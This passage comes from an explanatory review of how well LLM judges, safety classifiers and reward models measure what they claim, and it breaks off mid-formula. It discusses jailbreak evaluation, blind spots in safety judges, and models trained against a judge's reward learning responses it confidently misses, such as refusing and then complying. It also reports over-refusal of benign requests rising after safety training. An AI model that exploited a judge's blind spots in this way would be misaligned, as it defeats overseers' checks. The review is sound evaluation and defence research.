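A judge can rank texts by the right criterion and still be much stricter or more lenient than people. Sunkavalli's twelve judges all ranked the Brazilian essays about equally well, and their scores had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores. But on the scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B gave 30 points more than people on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 189 points fewer. Correlation doesn't measure this 219-point difference, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves a correlation unchanged.

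The human scores for these essays came from online correction services that didn't document their raters, so the exact position of zero is uncertain, but this doesn't affect the spread between judges. Two trained people scored each of the American essays, and their averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

These differences matter when there is a cut-off. With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge, Amazon's Nova Lite, failed many essays that people had passed. These made up 56% of all the essays Sunkavalli tested it on. Correcting the judge's average offset with 100 human-scored essays reduced this share to 10%, but the corrected judge also passed essays that people had failed, which made up another 16%. It still disagreed with people on whether about a quarter of the essays should pass, because much of the disagreement was about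 particular essays rather than the general standard.

A model upgrade can also shift the standard, even when the user changes nothing. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, and all five upgrades that Sunkavalli examined caused a larger shift than chance would explain. The rubric's wording also affected how judges ranked in severity. When he paraphrased the Portuguese rubric, the judges stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.89), but when he paraphrased the English one, the correlation was only 0.56.

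### Whether the verdict changes when the construct does

Most tests for bias change something that should not matter, such as an answer's length or position, and check whether the verdict stays the same. A judge can pass all of these tests without scoring the criterion, so Chen and colleagues also made edits that should change the verdict.

The judge has to decide only whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Suppose a study of one river basin supports the claim "The method may improve forecasts in this basin". Rewriting the claim in a more formal style doesn't make it stronger, so the verdict should stay the same. Replacing "this basin" with "all basins", or "may improve" with "improves", makes the claim too strong, so the verdict should change.

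Write J(x) for the judge's verdict on a text x, and T(x) for the edited text. Chen and colleagues define two probabilities:

- invariance, S, is the probability that J(T(x)) = J(x) when the edit leaves the correct verdict unchanged;
- construct sensitivity, R, is the probability that J(T(x)) ≠ J(x) when the edit changes the correct verdict.

A good judge has both S and R close to 1, but the value of S guarantees nothing about R. A judge that calls every claim justified has S = 1 and R = 0, since its verdict never changes. A judge that reverses its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. More generally, for any s and r between 0 and 1, a judge could keep its verdict with probability s after a harmless edit and change it with probability r after an edit that matters. This judge would have S = s and R = r. The two probabilities can be chosen independently because no edit is of both kinds.

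Unlike a real judge, the imaginary one has information about which kind of edit it is scoring. In practice, a judge's responses to the two kinds are connected, because a judge with a more sensitive cut-off will usually react to more edits of both. The proof is compatible with this connection, but it shows that even a very thorough test of S alone can't establish R.

The connection makes it harder to compare judges, since a judge could get a high R just by reacting to everything. Chen and colleagues therefore asked each judge for a graded score, chose a cut-off for that judge at which S was at least 0.90, and measured R at that cut-off.

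The researchers also needed to know that the edits worked as intended. One model wrote the edits, and a model from a different family checked them. Three people then read 478 pairs of sentences, without knowing which sentence had been edited, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed. This filtering left 246 edits that changed the construct and 96 that preserved it. The judges came from model families other than those two.

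| Judge | S | R |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 |

On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of the harmless edits and 31.9% of the edits that mattered. So they responded to the construct, but missed about two thirds of the changes to it. Llama 4 Scout would have tied for first on S alone, although it missed more than 90% of the changes.

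Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on R, even though it repeated its grade only 41% of the time when asked about the same sentence twice. Noise would also have changed its verdicts after harmless edits, but only about 8% of those changed, so noise can't account for much of its lead. Some low values of R may partly reflect coarse grading. GLM 4.7 Flash's grades allowed only two usable cut-offs, so a finer scale might have revealed more sensitivity.

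All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, and a flagship model might miss less. S probably looks better than it should, because Chen and colleagues dropped edits that pad or elaborate a sentence after annotators couldn't agree on whether such edits change what it claims. The remaining edits changed only format, style and word order, so the experiment didn't test the judges' well-known bias toward length.

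#### Which changes the judges missed

Some of the edits that changed the construct widened a claim's scope, for example from one population to several, and the others made the claim more confident. The judges reacted to 38.3% of the scope changes and 26.2% of the confidence changes. All seven reacted more to scope, although the difference was tiny for one of them.

Chen and colleagues predicted this gap between scope and confidence before running the experiment, reasoning that deleting "may" leaves no trace in the sentence. The detailed results don't fit that explanation very well. The judges missed most deleted hedges (R = 0.210), but they missed almost as many added intensifiers, such as "substantially" (0.235), which are visible in the sentence. They detected deleted conditions more often (0.379), although those deletions also leave no trace. The gap looks real for this set of edits, but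 its cause is still unclear.

The paper also predicts that asking a model to be accurate affects the two kinds of overclaiming in opposite directions, which would explain why such requests can make overclaiming worse. The abstract reports this as a result, but the body of the paper lists the experiment as not yet run.

Overclaiming matters to anyone who uses judges to review scientific writing. It is not known whether judges are equally insensitive to other constructs. R could plausibly be high for whether a response refuses a request, since the judges in SciIntBench mostly agreed with people on that.

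### Repeatable verdicts and biased ones

Norman and colleagues' title describes the same danger, but their evidence is about a different failure. They ran 16 judges several times on the same material and showed each pair of answers in both orders. A judge with no preference for either position should choose the first answer half the time, so position bias is the difference between its actual rate and one half.

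Qwen 3 8B, a small model, had both the highest test-retest reliability in the study (0.992) and the highest position bias (0.192), which means it chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Both judges would look excellent to a team that tested only repeatability, because a judge can favor one position consistently.

The other 19 judges in the bias test had position biases below 0.10, and several were below 0.01, so this combination is possible but not typical. Size and price didn't reliably predict position bias. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083, while the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini had 0.013.

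In Chen and colleagues' terms, swapping two answers is a harmless edit, so position bias is a failure of S. Test-retest reliability doesn't measure S because it involves no edit. A judge can therefore be repeatable but not invariant, like Qwen 3 8B, or invariant but not sensitive, like Llama 4 Scout.

Norman and colleagues also found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the judges' verdicts on MT-Bench, at most about 0.01 for any judge. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that surface features alone predict 67% of the human votes on that benchmark, since the judges match most of those votes. If people tend to prefer longer answers, a judge that agrees with people should show some correlation with length even if length has no effect on its verdicts. Norman and colleagues caution that they used a single prompt and a single measure of length bias.

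Judging every pair in both orders and combining the results is a simple remedy for position bias. No equally simple remedy is known for low sensitivity. Chen and colleagues predict that combining several judges, or several runs of one judge, would raise S without raising R, but they have not yet tested this.

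## Safety judges on unfamiliar inputs and in new roles

A team can use a safety judge for inputs or purposes it was not validated for and still call its output a safety score. The team may validate the judge on ordinary chatbot replies, then run it on replies to people who are trying to defeat a model's safeguards. It may treat a score for harmful requests as a prediction of harmful responses, or use the judge as the reward that trains the next model. Studies from 2026 have tested each of these uses.

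### Responses from attempts to defeat safeguards

Developers test a model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are attempts to make it produce output it should refuse, and a judge decides which attempts succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines whether judges still work on such output, given that the text may be distorted, every model has its own style, and some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others.

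The researchers used five methods to put 100 harmful requests to four open models. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers then compared four open safety judges with the human labels on 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so that random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Most judges did little better than that, and their accuracy depended on the combination of method and model. On responses to unmodified requests, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for a larger Gemma model. Moving the cut-off would not have helped much, since one judge's AUROC on Llama's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.

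These figures come from an unusually hard sample. To save labeling effort, the team showed people only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. A judge that worked exactly like StrongREJECT would call all of them harmful and score 50% on the balanced set, however well it handled everything else. For example, a hypothetical judge that correctly passes 900 obvious refusals and gets half of another 100 responses right is 95% accurate on the whole set but 50% accurate on the hard part. Plain requests were also among the hardest cases for Llama, although nothing had distorted those responses. The selection therefore probably explains much of the near-chance accuracy.

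The study gives stronger evidence that flags are unreliable in this setting. People considered 78% of the flagged responses harmless (the paper swaps the harmful and harmless percentages). Evaluations usually count an attempt as successful if the judge flags any response to the request, so the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of responses. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, the probability that it flags at least one of 100 harmless responses is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the team multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flags that people confirmed. This correction can only lower a rate, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had passed.

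Adding judges didn't solve the problem. Judges with an overall accuracy of 51% to 59% were right on only 17% to 30% of the responses that all the other judges got wrong. The team also offers a benchmark limited to the 41 kinds of request that judges handle best, where their accuracy averages 70%. Scores on this benchmark are more trustworthy, but it leaves out the harms that are hard to recognise, an omission Messick would have called construct underrepresentation.

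The three-evaluator set-up in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) did much better, matching human labels on 89.0% of 600 attempts, though it missed 33% of the successful biology attempts. *AI Security Leaderboard* counts an attempt as successful only if the response is specific enough for an expert to assess, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts compliance even if the instructions would never work.

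Safety judges can also miss harmful responses. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), small graders agreed with a frontier judge on nearly four fifths of the responses but under-reported successful jailbreaks by a factor of more than twenty, because they classed compliance as evasion. Overall agreement is a poor check for this error when most responses are refusals.

One way to handle such errors is to grade systems relative to a fixed reference instead of relying on absolute rates. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) does this because its chosen group of judges passes 16.4% of hazardous responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones. It also warns against reading its unsafe-response rates as precise. Relative grading removes errors that affect every system equally, but not those that depend on a model's style, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judge accuracy varied between models.

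### Harmful requests and harmful responses

A request for help poisoning someone is harmful even if every model refuses it. Whether it leads to a harmful response also depends on which model answers, how its responses are sampled and who judges them. Developers often validate a filter by checking that it separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then expect it to stop the requests that would produce a harmful response.

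In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation. They trained a score to separate harmful requests from safe ones. They compute it from a model's attention (the internal weights that determine how much each part of a text influences the rest) before the model writes anything. They took 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, each in a plain and a disguised version, had Llama-3.1-8B answer them, and labelled the answers with Llama Guard 3.

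| Measure | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that led to harmful output | 5% | 27% |
| AUROC for harmful against benign requests | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC for successful against failed harmful requests | 0.128 | 0.220 |

The score measures harmful intent well, even when requests are disguised. Among harmful requests, however, it is usually lower for those that succeed than for those that fail. Helpfulness models showed the same kind of reversal when they scored answers to dangerous requests above refusals.

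A filter built on the score, with a threshold that blocked 5.7% of benign requests, stopped 31 of the 73 disguised requests that would have failed anyway but only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded. It still reduced harm, stopping about 2.6 times as many successful requests as random blocking would have while blocking the same share of benign requests. But 35% of the disguised requests it let through led to harmful outcomes, compared with 27% of all the disguised requests.

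A plausible explanation for the reversal is that models learn to refuse requests they can recognise as harmful, so an easily recognised request gets both a high score and a refusal. Luo and colleagues similarly hypothesise that disguising a request weakens the features the score relies on and separately changes whether the model complies. Their experiment doesn't identify the cause.

They also showed that the internal measurements contained the information needed to predict success. A new score trained on outcomes, using the same measurements, had an AUROC of 0.930 on disguised requests and 0.875 on a kind of disguise it had not seen in training. At the same level of blocking, only 6.2% of the requests it let through led to harm. The original score therefore failed because of the labels it was trained on.

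The main result is based on only 27 successes, and all the outcome labels are automated. A second judge found just 14 successes, but the AUROC for the original score was again 0.220. Across nine combinations of score and target model, six confidence intervals were entirely below chance and none were entirely above it. Mistral complied with 68% of the plain harmful requests, and the AUROC stayed near or below chance when it was the target, so the reversal may be weaker for models that rarely refuse.

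### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

Luo and colleagues then changed only the requests and kept the original construct, harmful intent. A score can fail on new requests in three ways, and each needs a different fix.

Suppose a safety judge gives two harmful requests scores of 0.4 and 0.3, and two benign ones 0.2 and 0.1. It ranks both harmful requests above both benign ones, but a threshold of 0.5 misses the harmful ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would fix that. If the scores are meant as probabilities, they are also badly calibrated, since requests that score 0.4 and 0.3 are always harmful. A formula that raises the scores without changing their order could correct this. Neither fix would work if the benign requests had scored higher than the harmful ones.

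In the results below, calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency of harm. F1 combines the share of flagged requests that are harmful with the share of harmful requests that are flagged. A perfect F1 is 1.

| Requests | AUROC | Calibration error | F1, old threshold | F1, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
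| Paraphrased | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| Translated into French | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |
| WildJailbreak, another dataset | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |

On WildJailbreak, the ranking got somewhat worse and the old threshold became nearly useless. Choosing a new threshold recovered part of the loss but required labelled examples from the new dataset. Recalibrating on the original data alone worked about as well on WildJailbreak (an F1 of 0.667). But the same recalibration raised the error from 0.041 to 0.171 on prompts translated out of English and back, so it isn't safe to apply everywhere.

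More drastic changes to the surface of the text reduced the ranking to near chance. When the researchers altered the harmful and benign requests in the same way, AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52. When they altered only the harmful requests, AUROC was still 0.85 to 0.89, because the score was detecting the alteration. In that one-sided test, a simple statistic about the characters, computed without a language model, separated the two groups almost perfectly.

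### A safety judge as a training reward

Jev is a commercial judge that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability and no explanation. Because it is cheap, a team might use it to score the many thousands of responses a model produces during reinforcement learning. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) checked Jev before using it this way.

Jev's confidence in a verdict is max(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability it assigns to the response being harmful. A stronger judge could review any verdict with confidence below 0.93, so the dangerous errors are harmful responses that Jev passes with confidence of 0.93 or higher. On human-labelled responses, Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful ones (11.2%) with this level of confidence and never flagged a harmless one with it. Jev was still well calibrated on average, with an error of 0.014, so good average calibration does not rule out frequent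 confident mistakes of one kind.

Replacing Jev with another judge would not have eliminated these misses. At the same rate of referral to a stronger judge, Llama Guard 3 and another classifier, WildGuard, confidently missed 15 and 16 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently missed. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, each would have missed about three. A new version of Jev confidently missed 29. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.99 cut the misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but the stronger judge would then have had to review 63% of all responses.

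#### Why training changes the importance of an error

A benchmark reports an average over a fixed set of responses, whereas training changes how often a model gives each response. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, which Rafailov and colleagues analysed, the ideal trained model gives response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward, and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Suppose that a model answers a dangerous request with a refusal 60% of the time, with harm that the judge recognises 38% of the time, and with harm that it misses 2% of the time. Recognised harm earns close to 0. With β = 0.05, the result depends on a small difference between the other two rewards (all numbers are invented):

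| Reward for a refusal | Reward for missed harm | Missed harm before | Missed harm after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 2% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 2% | 3.2% |
| 0.94 | 0.99 | 2% | 8.3% |

The judge initially misses 2 of every 40 harmful responses in every row, so a benchmark would show the same miss rate for each. During training, the harmful responses the judge misses become rarer if they get slightly less reward than a refusal, and several times more common if they get slightly more. In all three cases, nearly all the remaining harmful responses are ones the judge can't detect.

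#### What happened in training

Lee and colleagues trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for 300 steps per run. Two other judges that had no influence on the reward measured the harm. The researchers tracked the share of harmful responses that the training judge confidently passed. They also multiplied this share by the overall harm rate to get the fraction of all responses to harmful requests that were both harmful and confidently passed.

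These results compare one outside judge's scores for two Llama runs in the first 50 steps and the second half of training. One run used 1 − p as the reward for responses to harmful requests. The other gave a reward of 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

| Reward | Harmful responses | Share confidently passed | Amount confidently passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − p | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
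| 1 or 0 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |

When the reward was the judge's probability, the amount of harm the judge missed fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven. In most of these runs, missed harm still rose as a share of the remaining harm, because training removed the recognised harm faster. Anyone who looked only at the share would have concluded that the model was learning to exploit the judge. With an all-or-nothing reward from the same judge, the amount of missed harm rose significantly in both runs.

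The invented example suggests a reason. Under the rounded, all-or-nothing reward, a refusal and a harmful response that the judge confidently mistakes for safe both earn 1, so the reward doesn't favour the refusal. The probability reward probably still gives the refusal a small advantage. The all-or-nothing reward also gives the model less to learn from. Training compares eight responses to each request, and for harmful requests, all eight earned the same all-or-nothing reward in 92% of groups, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward.

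Both rewards would have looked successful on HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 28.7% to about 16.5% with the all-or-nothing reward, and to 4.0% and 15.3% in the two main runs that used the probability as the reward. However, on a test of requests that look harmful but mostly are not, Qwen refused 18% before training and 48% and 77% afterwards. Adding a reward for helpfulness on ordinary requests gave Llama its lowest HarmBench rates (1.7% and 3.3%) and better general answers than before training, but Qwen's general answers were still worse than before.

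The blind spot looks smaller when measured by human labels than by the outside judges' labels. Two people checked 60 late responses that Jev had confidently passed and one of the outside judges had flagged, and only 13.3% received a final label of harmful. The two annotators often disagreed (a kappa of 0.21), and they did not both label any of the 60 harmful. In the whole audit, people labelled ten confidently passed responses harmful, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them. Stronger judges may share the blind spot, or those ten responses may be cases where people disagree about what counts as harm. The audit covered only two runs with the probability reward, so nobody has checked by hand whether the all-or-nothing reward really increased missed harm.

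The results also depended on which outside judge was used. When WildGuard supplied the reward, missed harm did not change under one outside judge but rose in both runs under the other, and one of those increases was significant (from 0.95% to 2.01%). Most of the responses behind the increase opened with a refusal and then gave the requested content.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts about training

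Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on benchmark comparisons. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relation between this accuracy and the quality of the model trained with the reward model. Work from 2025 gives two explanations.

A reward model's accuracy does not depend on how far apart its scores are. Suppose a model gives two responses equally often. A reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 is as accurate as one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1, but the variance of its rewards is 0.0001 instead of 0.16. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow.

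Their experiments used one reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. They trained a small language model with several imperfect copies of ArmoRM, and with a version that ranked everything correctly but had its scores squeezed together. After one pass through the data, improvement as scored by ArmoRM correlated 0.83 with the variance of the rewards and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard dataset. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed version, which they built to show that a reward model can rank correctly and still produce little improvement. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with improvement, at 0.94. Accuracy matters more in longer training, because an inaccurate reward eventually stops helping and can make the model worse.

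The other explanation is that benchmarks often test the wrong comparisons. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang et al., 2025) studied 14 reward models on mathematics, where the right answer is not in dispute. It measured how far each model's scores drifted from true accuracy as optimisation increased. Results on a common benchmark design, which compares human-written solutions with wrong solutions from a version of GPT-4, explained at most 3% of the variation in that drift. The human solutions were much shorter, so a reward model could score well by preferring short answers. Results on a design that compares one right solution with nine wrong ones from various models explained 80% to 94%.

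Better benchmarks help more with some uses of reward models than with others. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its scores strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several responses. The scores are only a helpful signal for training, because results can drop sharply when the reward model and the model it trains come from different families. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks on the narrower task of matching individual users' preferences, and their rank correlations with the results of training were only 0.03 to 0.37. Picking a response and training a model are different decisions in Kane's sense, and evidence for one transfers poorly to the other.

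### A safety model built for both jobs

A single model can still be designed to both classify responses and train other models. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) presents one designed for both from the start. It reads a conversation, a response and a written safety policy, and gives a label and a score between 0 and 1.

The researchers trained the judge on two kinds of example at once. From labelled responses, it learned where the line between safe and unsafe lies, which gives its scores a fixed reference point that ordinary preference pairs lack. It learned about degree from pairs of policies, each applying a strict and a lenient version of the same rule to the same response. The researchers kept a pair only if a statistical test confirmed that the strict version was stricter.

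As a classifier, the model had an F1 of 0.946 on one set of unfamiliar policies, compared with 0.869 for the best alternative, and its calibration error was about half as large. On a second set its lead was small (0.758 against 0.734), and on one familiar dataset a larger reasoning model beat it. It correctly ordered 76% of pairs from a separate set of human safety preferences, compared with 64% for the best of the other models tested. Most of its advantage in ordering came from training on the pairs of policies.

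The team then used it, together with a helpfulness reward, to train a language model for five settings such as film production and language learning. These are averages over the five settings for one of the two training methods, and higher is better:

| Safety reward | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.73 | 4.44 | 3.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted as a judge | 0.90 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
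| The configurable model | 0.81 | 4.80 | 3.87 |

The configurable model had the best combined score in every setting under both training methods. With this method, however, the prompted judge produced safer but much less helpful responses in all five settings, so a developer who cared most about safety might still choose it. The published figures for Llama Guard are identical in two settings, probably because one set was copied by mistake.

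These results support using the model both as a classifier and as a reward, and most evaluators have less evidence for use in a second role. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether a model trained for a long time on this reward could learn to exploit it. Lee and colleagues' measure of harmful responses confidently rated safe could be applied directly to the classifier, since it also produces a probability that a response is safe.

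## How to test an evaluator before giving it a new use

A team that wants to reuse an evaluator can find out with fairly little effort whether the idea is hopeless, but measuring how well it works takes more effort. Suppose a company owns a helpfulness reward model and wants to use it as a safety filter that holds back any chatbot reply scoring below a threshold. The company and its numbers are invented.

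### Stating the claim

"The score measures safety" is too vague to test. The company needs a claim that names the property, the inputs and the decision, such as "If our chatbot's reply to a customer scores below the threshold, it would probably help someone injure themselves or another person, so we should hold it back."

Before testing, the team should also decide what results would make it drop the idea of using the model as a filter. For example, it might require the filter to catch at least 90% of harmful replies (sensitivity) and let through at least 95% of harmless ones (specificity). If the team chose these figures after seeing the results, it could easily justify accepting whatever the model had achieved.

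### Collecting labels for the new construct

Three people then label replies as harmful or harmless under the company's definition, without seeing the model's scores. How often they agree gives a rough idea of how well any evaluator could do. If they hardly agree, the company should fix its definition before testing anything.

A random sample of replies is necessary but not enough. If 5% of replies are harmful, 400 random ones contain about 20 harmful ones. A filter that catches 18 of those 20 could have a true sensitivity from about 70% to 98%. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend combining a random sample with deliberately difficult cases. For this filter, the difficult cases should include answers and refusals to both dangerous and harmless requests, so that a model that simply rewards refusals can't pass. The company should report results for the two samples separately, because only the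 random one resembles its real traffic.

It also needs ratings of how helpful the same replies are, preferably from different people to avoid a halo effect.

### Checking the test set itself

A model can match the labels in a test set without measuring the construct if superficial features predict the labels. In the company's set, the harmless replies might mostly be short apologies and the harmful ones long lists of instructions. To check for this, the company can train a simple predictor that uses only length, punctuation, formatting and fragments of spelling, and count how often it matches the labels on replies it wasn't trained on. If the predictor is right 85% of the time, a reward model being right 88% of the time is very little evidence that it measures the construct.

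Chen and colleagues ran this check on five public label sets that researchers use to validate judges and reward models. Four of them contain pairs of responses, so guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Label set | Surface-only predictor correct |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |

The predictor did only slightly better than chance on HelpSteer2, the fifth set, which rates responses individually. The paper's abstract gives a range of 55% to 67% for all five sets, but that range covers only the other four.

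RewardBench was designed to stop models from scoring well by preferring long answers. According to Chen and colleagues, it overcorrects, and always choosing the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench was the least vulnerable to this kind of shortcut, probably because it presents its responses in three deliberately different styles. The company could copy this by including short and long versions of both harmful and harmless replies.

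The public sets can still be useful despite these results. A judge that gets 95% of RewardBench right must be using more than this predictor does, though one that gets 65% right may not be. The predictor also learned each set's quirks from that set's own labels. In the only two cases where Chen and colleagues could train it on one set and test it on another, it lost much of its advantage, so a judge that has never seen a set may not benefit from those quirks. But a large model can pick up subtler cues than a simple predictor can, so a low score for the predictor doesn't prove that a set is free of such cues. A high score doesn't prove that the labels are wrong either, because length will predict people's votes if they really do prefer longer answers.

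### Agreement with the new construct, separation from the old one

The reward model now scores the labelled replies. Harmful replies should score lower than harmless ones, and the scores should follow people's harm labels more closely than their helpfulness ratings, as Campbell and Fiske's matrix requires. The company can also compare harmful and harmless replies that people rated equally helpful. If the harmful ones don't score lower, the scores provide no information about harm beyond what the helpfulness ratings provide.

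A pure helpfulness model will probably fail this test. The helpfulness models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained almost always preferred answering a dangerous request to refusing it. A couple of dozen such pairs would reveal a preference that consistent, so the company could run the test on the first afternoon, before it pays anyone to label hundreds of replies.

If the model fails and the company trains it further on half of the harm labels, the result is a new evaluator, which has to pass the same checks on labels it wasn't trained on.

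### Editing replies in both directions

The retrained model may still rely on features that just happen to accompany harm in the company's data. To test for this, the company changes the maximum dose in a reply about a painkiller to a lethal one, or deletes a warning against mixing two cleaning products from another reply. Either edit should lower the score. The company also rewrites the same replies more formally or reorders their sentences, which should hardly change the score. These edits test what Chen and colleagues call construct sensitivity and invariance. Because the original and edited replies answer the same prompt, the company can run this test before it has a threshold.

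People need to check what each edit changed. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to pad sentences without changing their claims, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. Annotators judged that about two thirds of the first 46 padded sentences claimed more than the originals. An automatic filter for such phrases cut that share to 11%. The company should therefore write more edits than it needs, since some will fail the check. Even then, the results apply only to the kinds of edit it tried.

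### Setting and testing a threshold

The company then splits its remaining labelled replies in half. It uses one half to find a threshold that catches 90% of the harmful replies, and the other half to measure how well that threshold works. If it used the same replies for both, the threshold would look better than it is, because it would be partly fitted to chance features of those replies.

All these replies should come from the company's own chatbot, since Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that thresholds can behave very differently on a second dataset. The company should also check each major topic separately, because a reward model's offset can vary between topics. A filter that holds back 5% of harmless replies overall might hold back 30% of the harmless replies about medicines.

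### What a flag means when harm is rare

Suppose the filter meets both targets, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and 5% of replies are harmful. Out of 10,000 replies:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Let through | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The filter flags 9.25% of replies, and only 450 of its 925 flags (48.6%) are correct. On a test set in which half the replies were harmful, 95% of its flags would be correct. A team that reported the flagged share as the share of harmful replies would report nearly twice the true figure.

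A simple correction recovers the true figure. Write θ for the true share of harmful replies, p for the flagged share, q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity. The flags consist of harmful replies that the filter catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake, so

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 0.05.

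Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and estimates the two error rates from a human-labelled calibration set. The formula corrects only the total, so the company still can't identify which 475 flags are wrong.

The correction also fails if the error rates were measured in a different setting. Suppose the company measured them on blatantly dangerous requests, but harm in its real traffic is subtler, so the filter catches only 60% of harmful replies and lets through 98% of harmless ones. The filter then flags 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 4.9% of replies, and the correction with the old rates gives −0.1%. The company can at least tell that something is wrong, because a share can't be negative. If the filter instead still caught 90% of harmful replies but let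 through only 90% of harmless ones, it would flag 14%, and the correction would give 10.6%, which is believable but over twice the true share.

A medical test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, 2016). For automated judges, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that one calibration set can serve several chatbots only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. Studies of safety judges give little reason to expect equal error rates. The paper also warns that the correction becomes unstable for weak judges, because q₀ + q₁ − 1 is then close to zero.

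Error rates measured in the right setting also have to be precise. If the company estimated its specificity of 0.95 from 100 harmless replies, the uncertainty in that number alone would add about 5 percentage points either way to an estimate of 5%. With 1,000 replies, it would add about 1.5 points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles this uncertainty well. It used 164 human-labelled pairs to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, included the uncertainty about both error rates in its confidence intervals, and stated its assumption that the rates were the same for all pairs.

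If a judge flags nothing, no correction to its flag rate will give a useful estimate of how often failures occur. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a batch of agent conversations with no flags, and concludes that a rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without human data. If people had established, for example, that the judge catches 20% of failures in that setting, zero flags in 1,000 independent conversations would make a true rate above 1.5% unlikely.

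### Whether a judge can replace a human labeler

The company may also want to replace its labelers with a language-model judge. If the judge matches the majority label 80% of the time, that figure is hard to interpret, because individual labelers don't always match the majority either. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the judge with each labeler in turn. The test needs at least three labelers and usually 50 to 100 items.

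Suppose labelers A and B call a reply harmful, C calls it harmless, and the judge calls it harmful. Leave out C, and the judge matches both remaining people while C matches neither, so the judge wins. Leave out A instead, and the judge and A each match one of the other two, which is a tie and counts for both. Over all the items, let ρ_J be the share on which the judge does at least as well as A, and ρ_A the share on which A does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats A if

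ρ_J > ρ_A − ε

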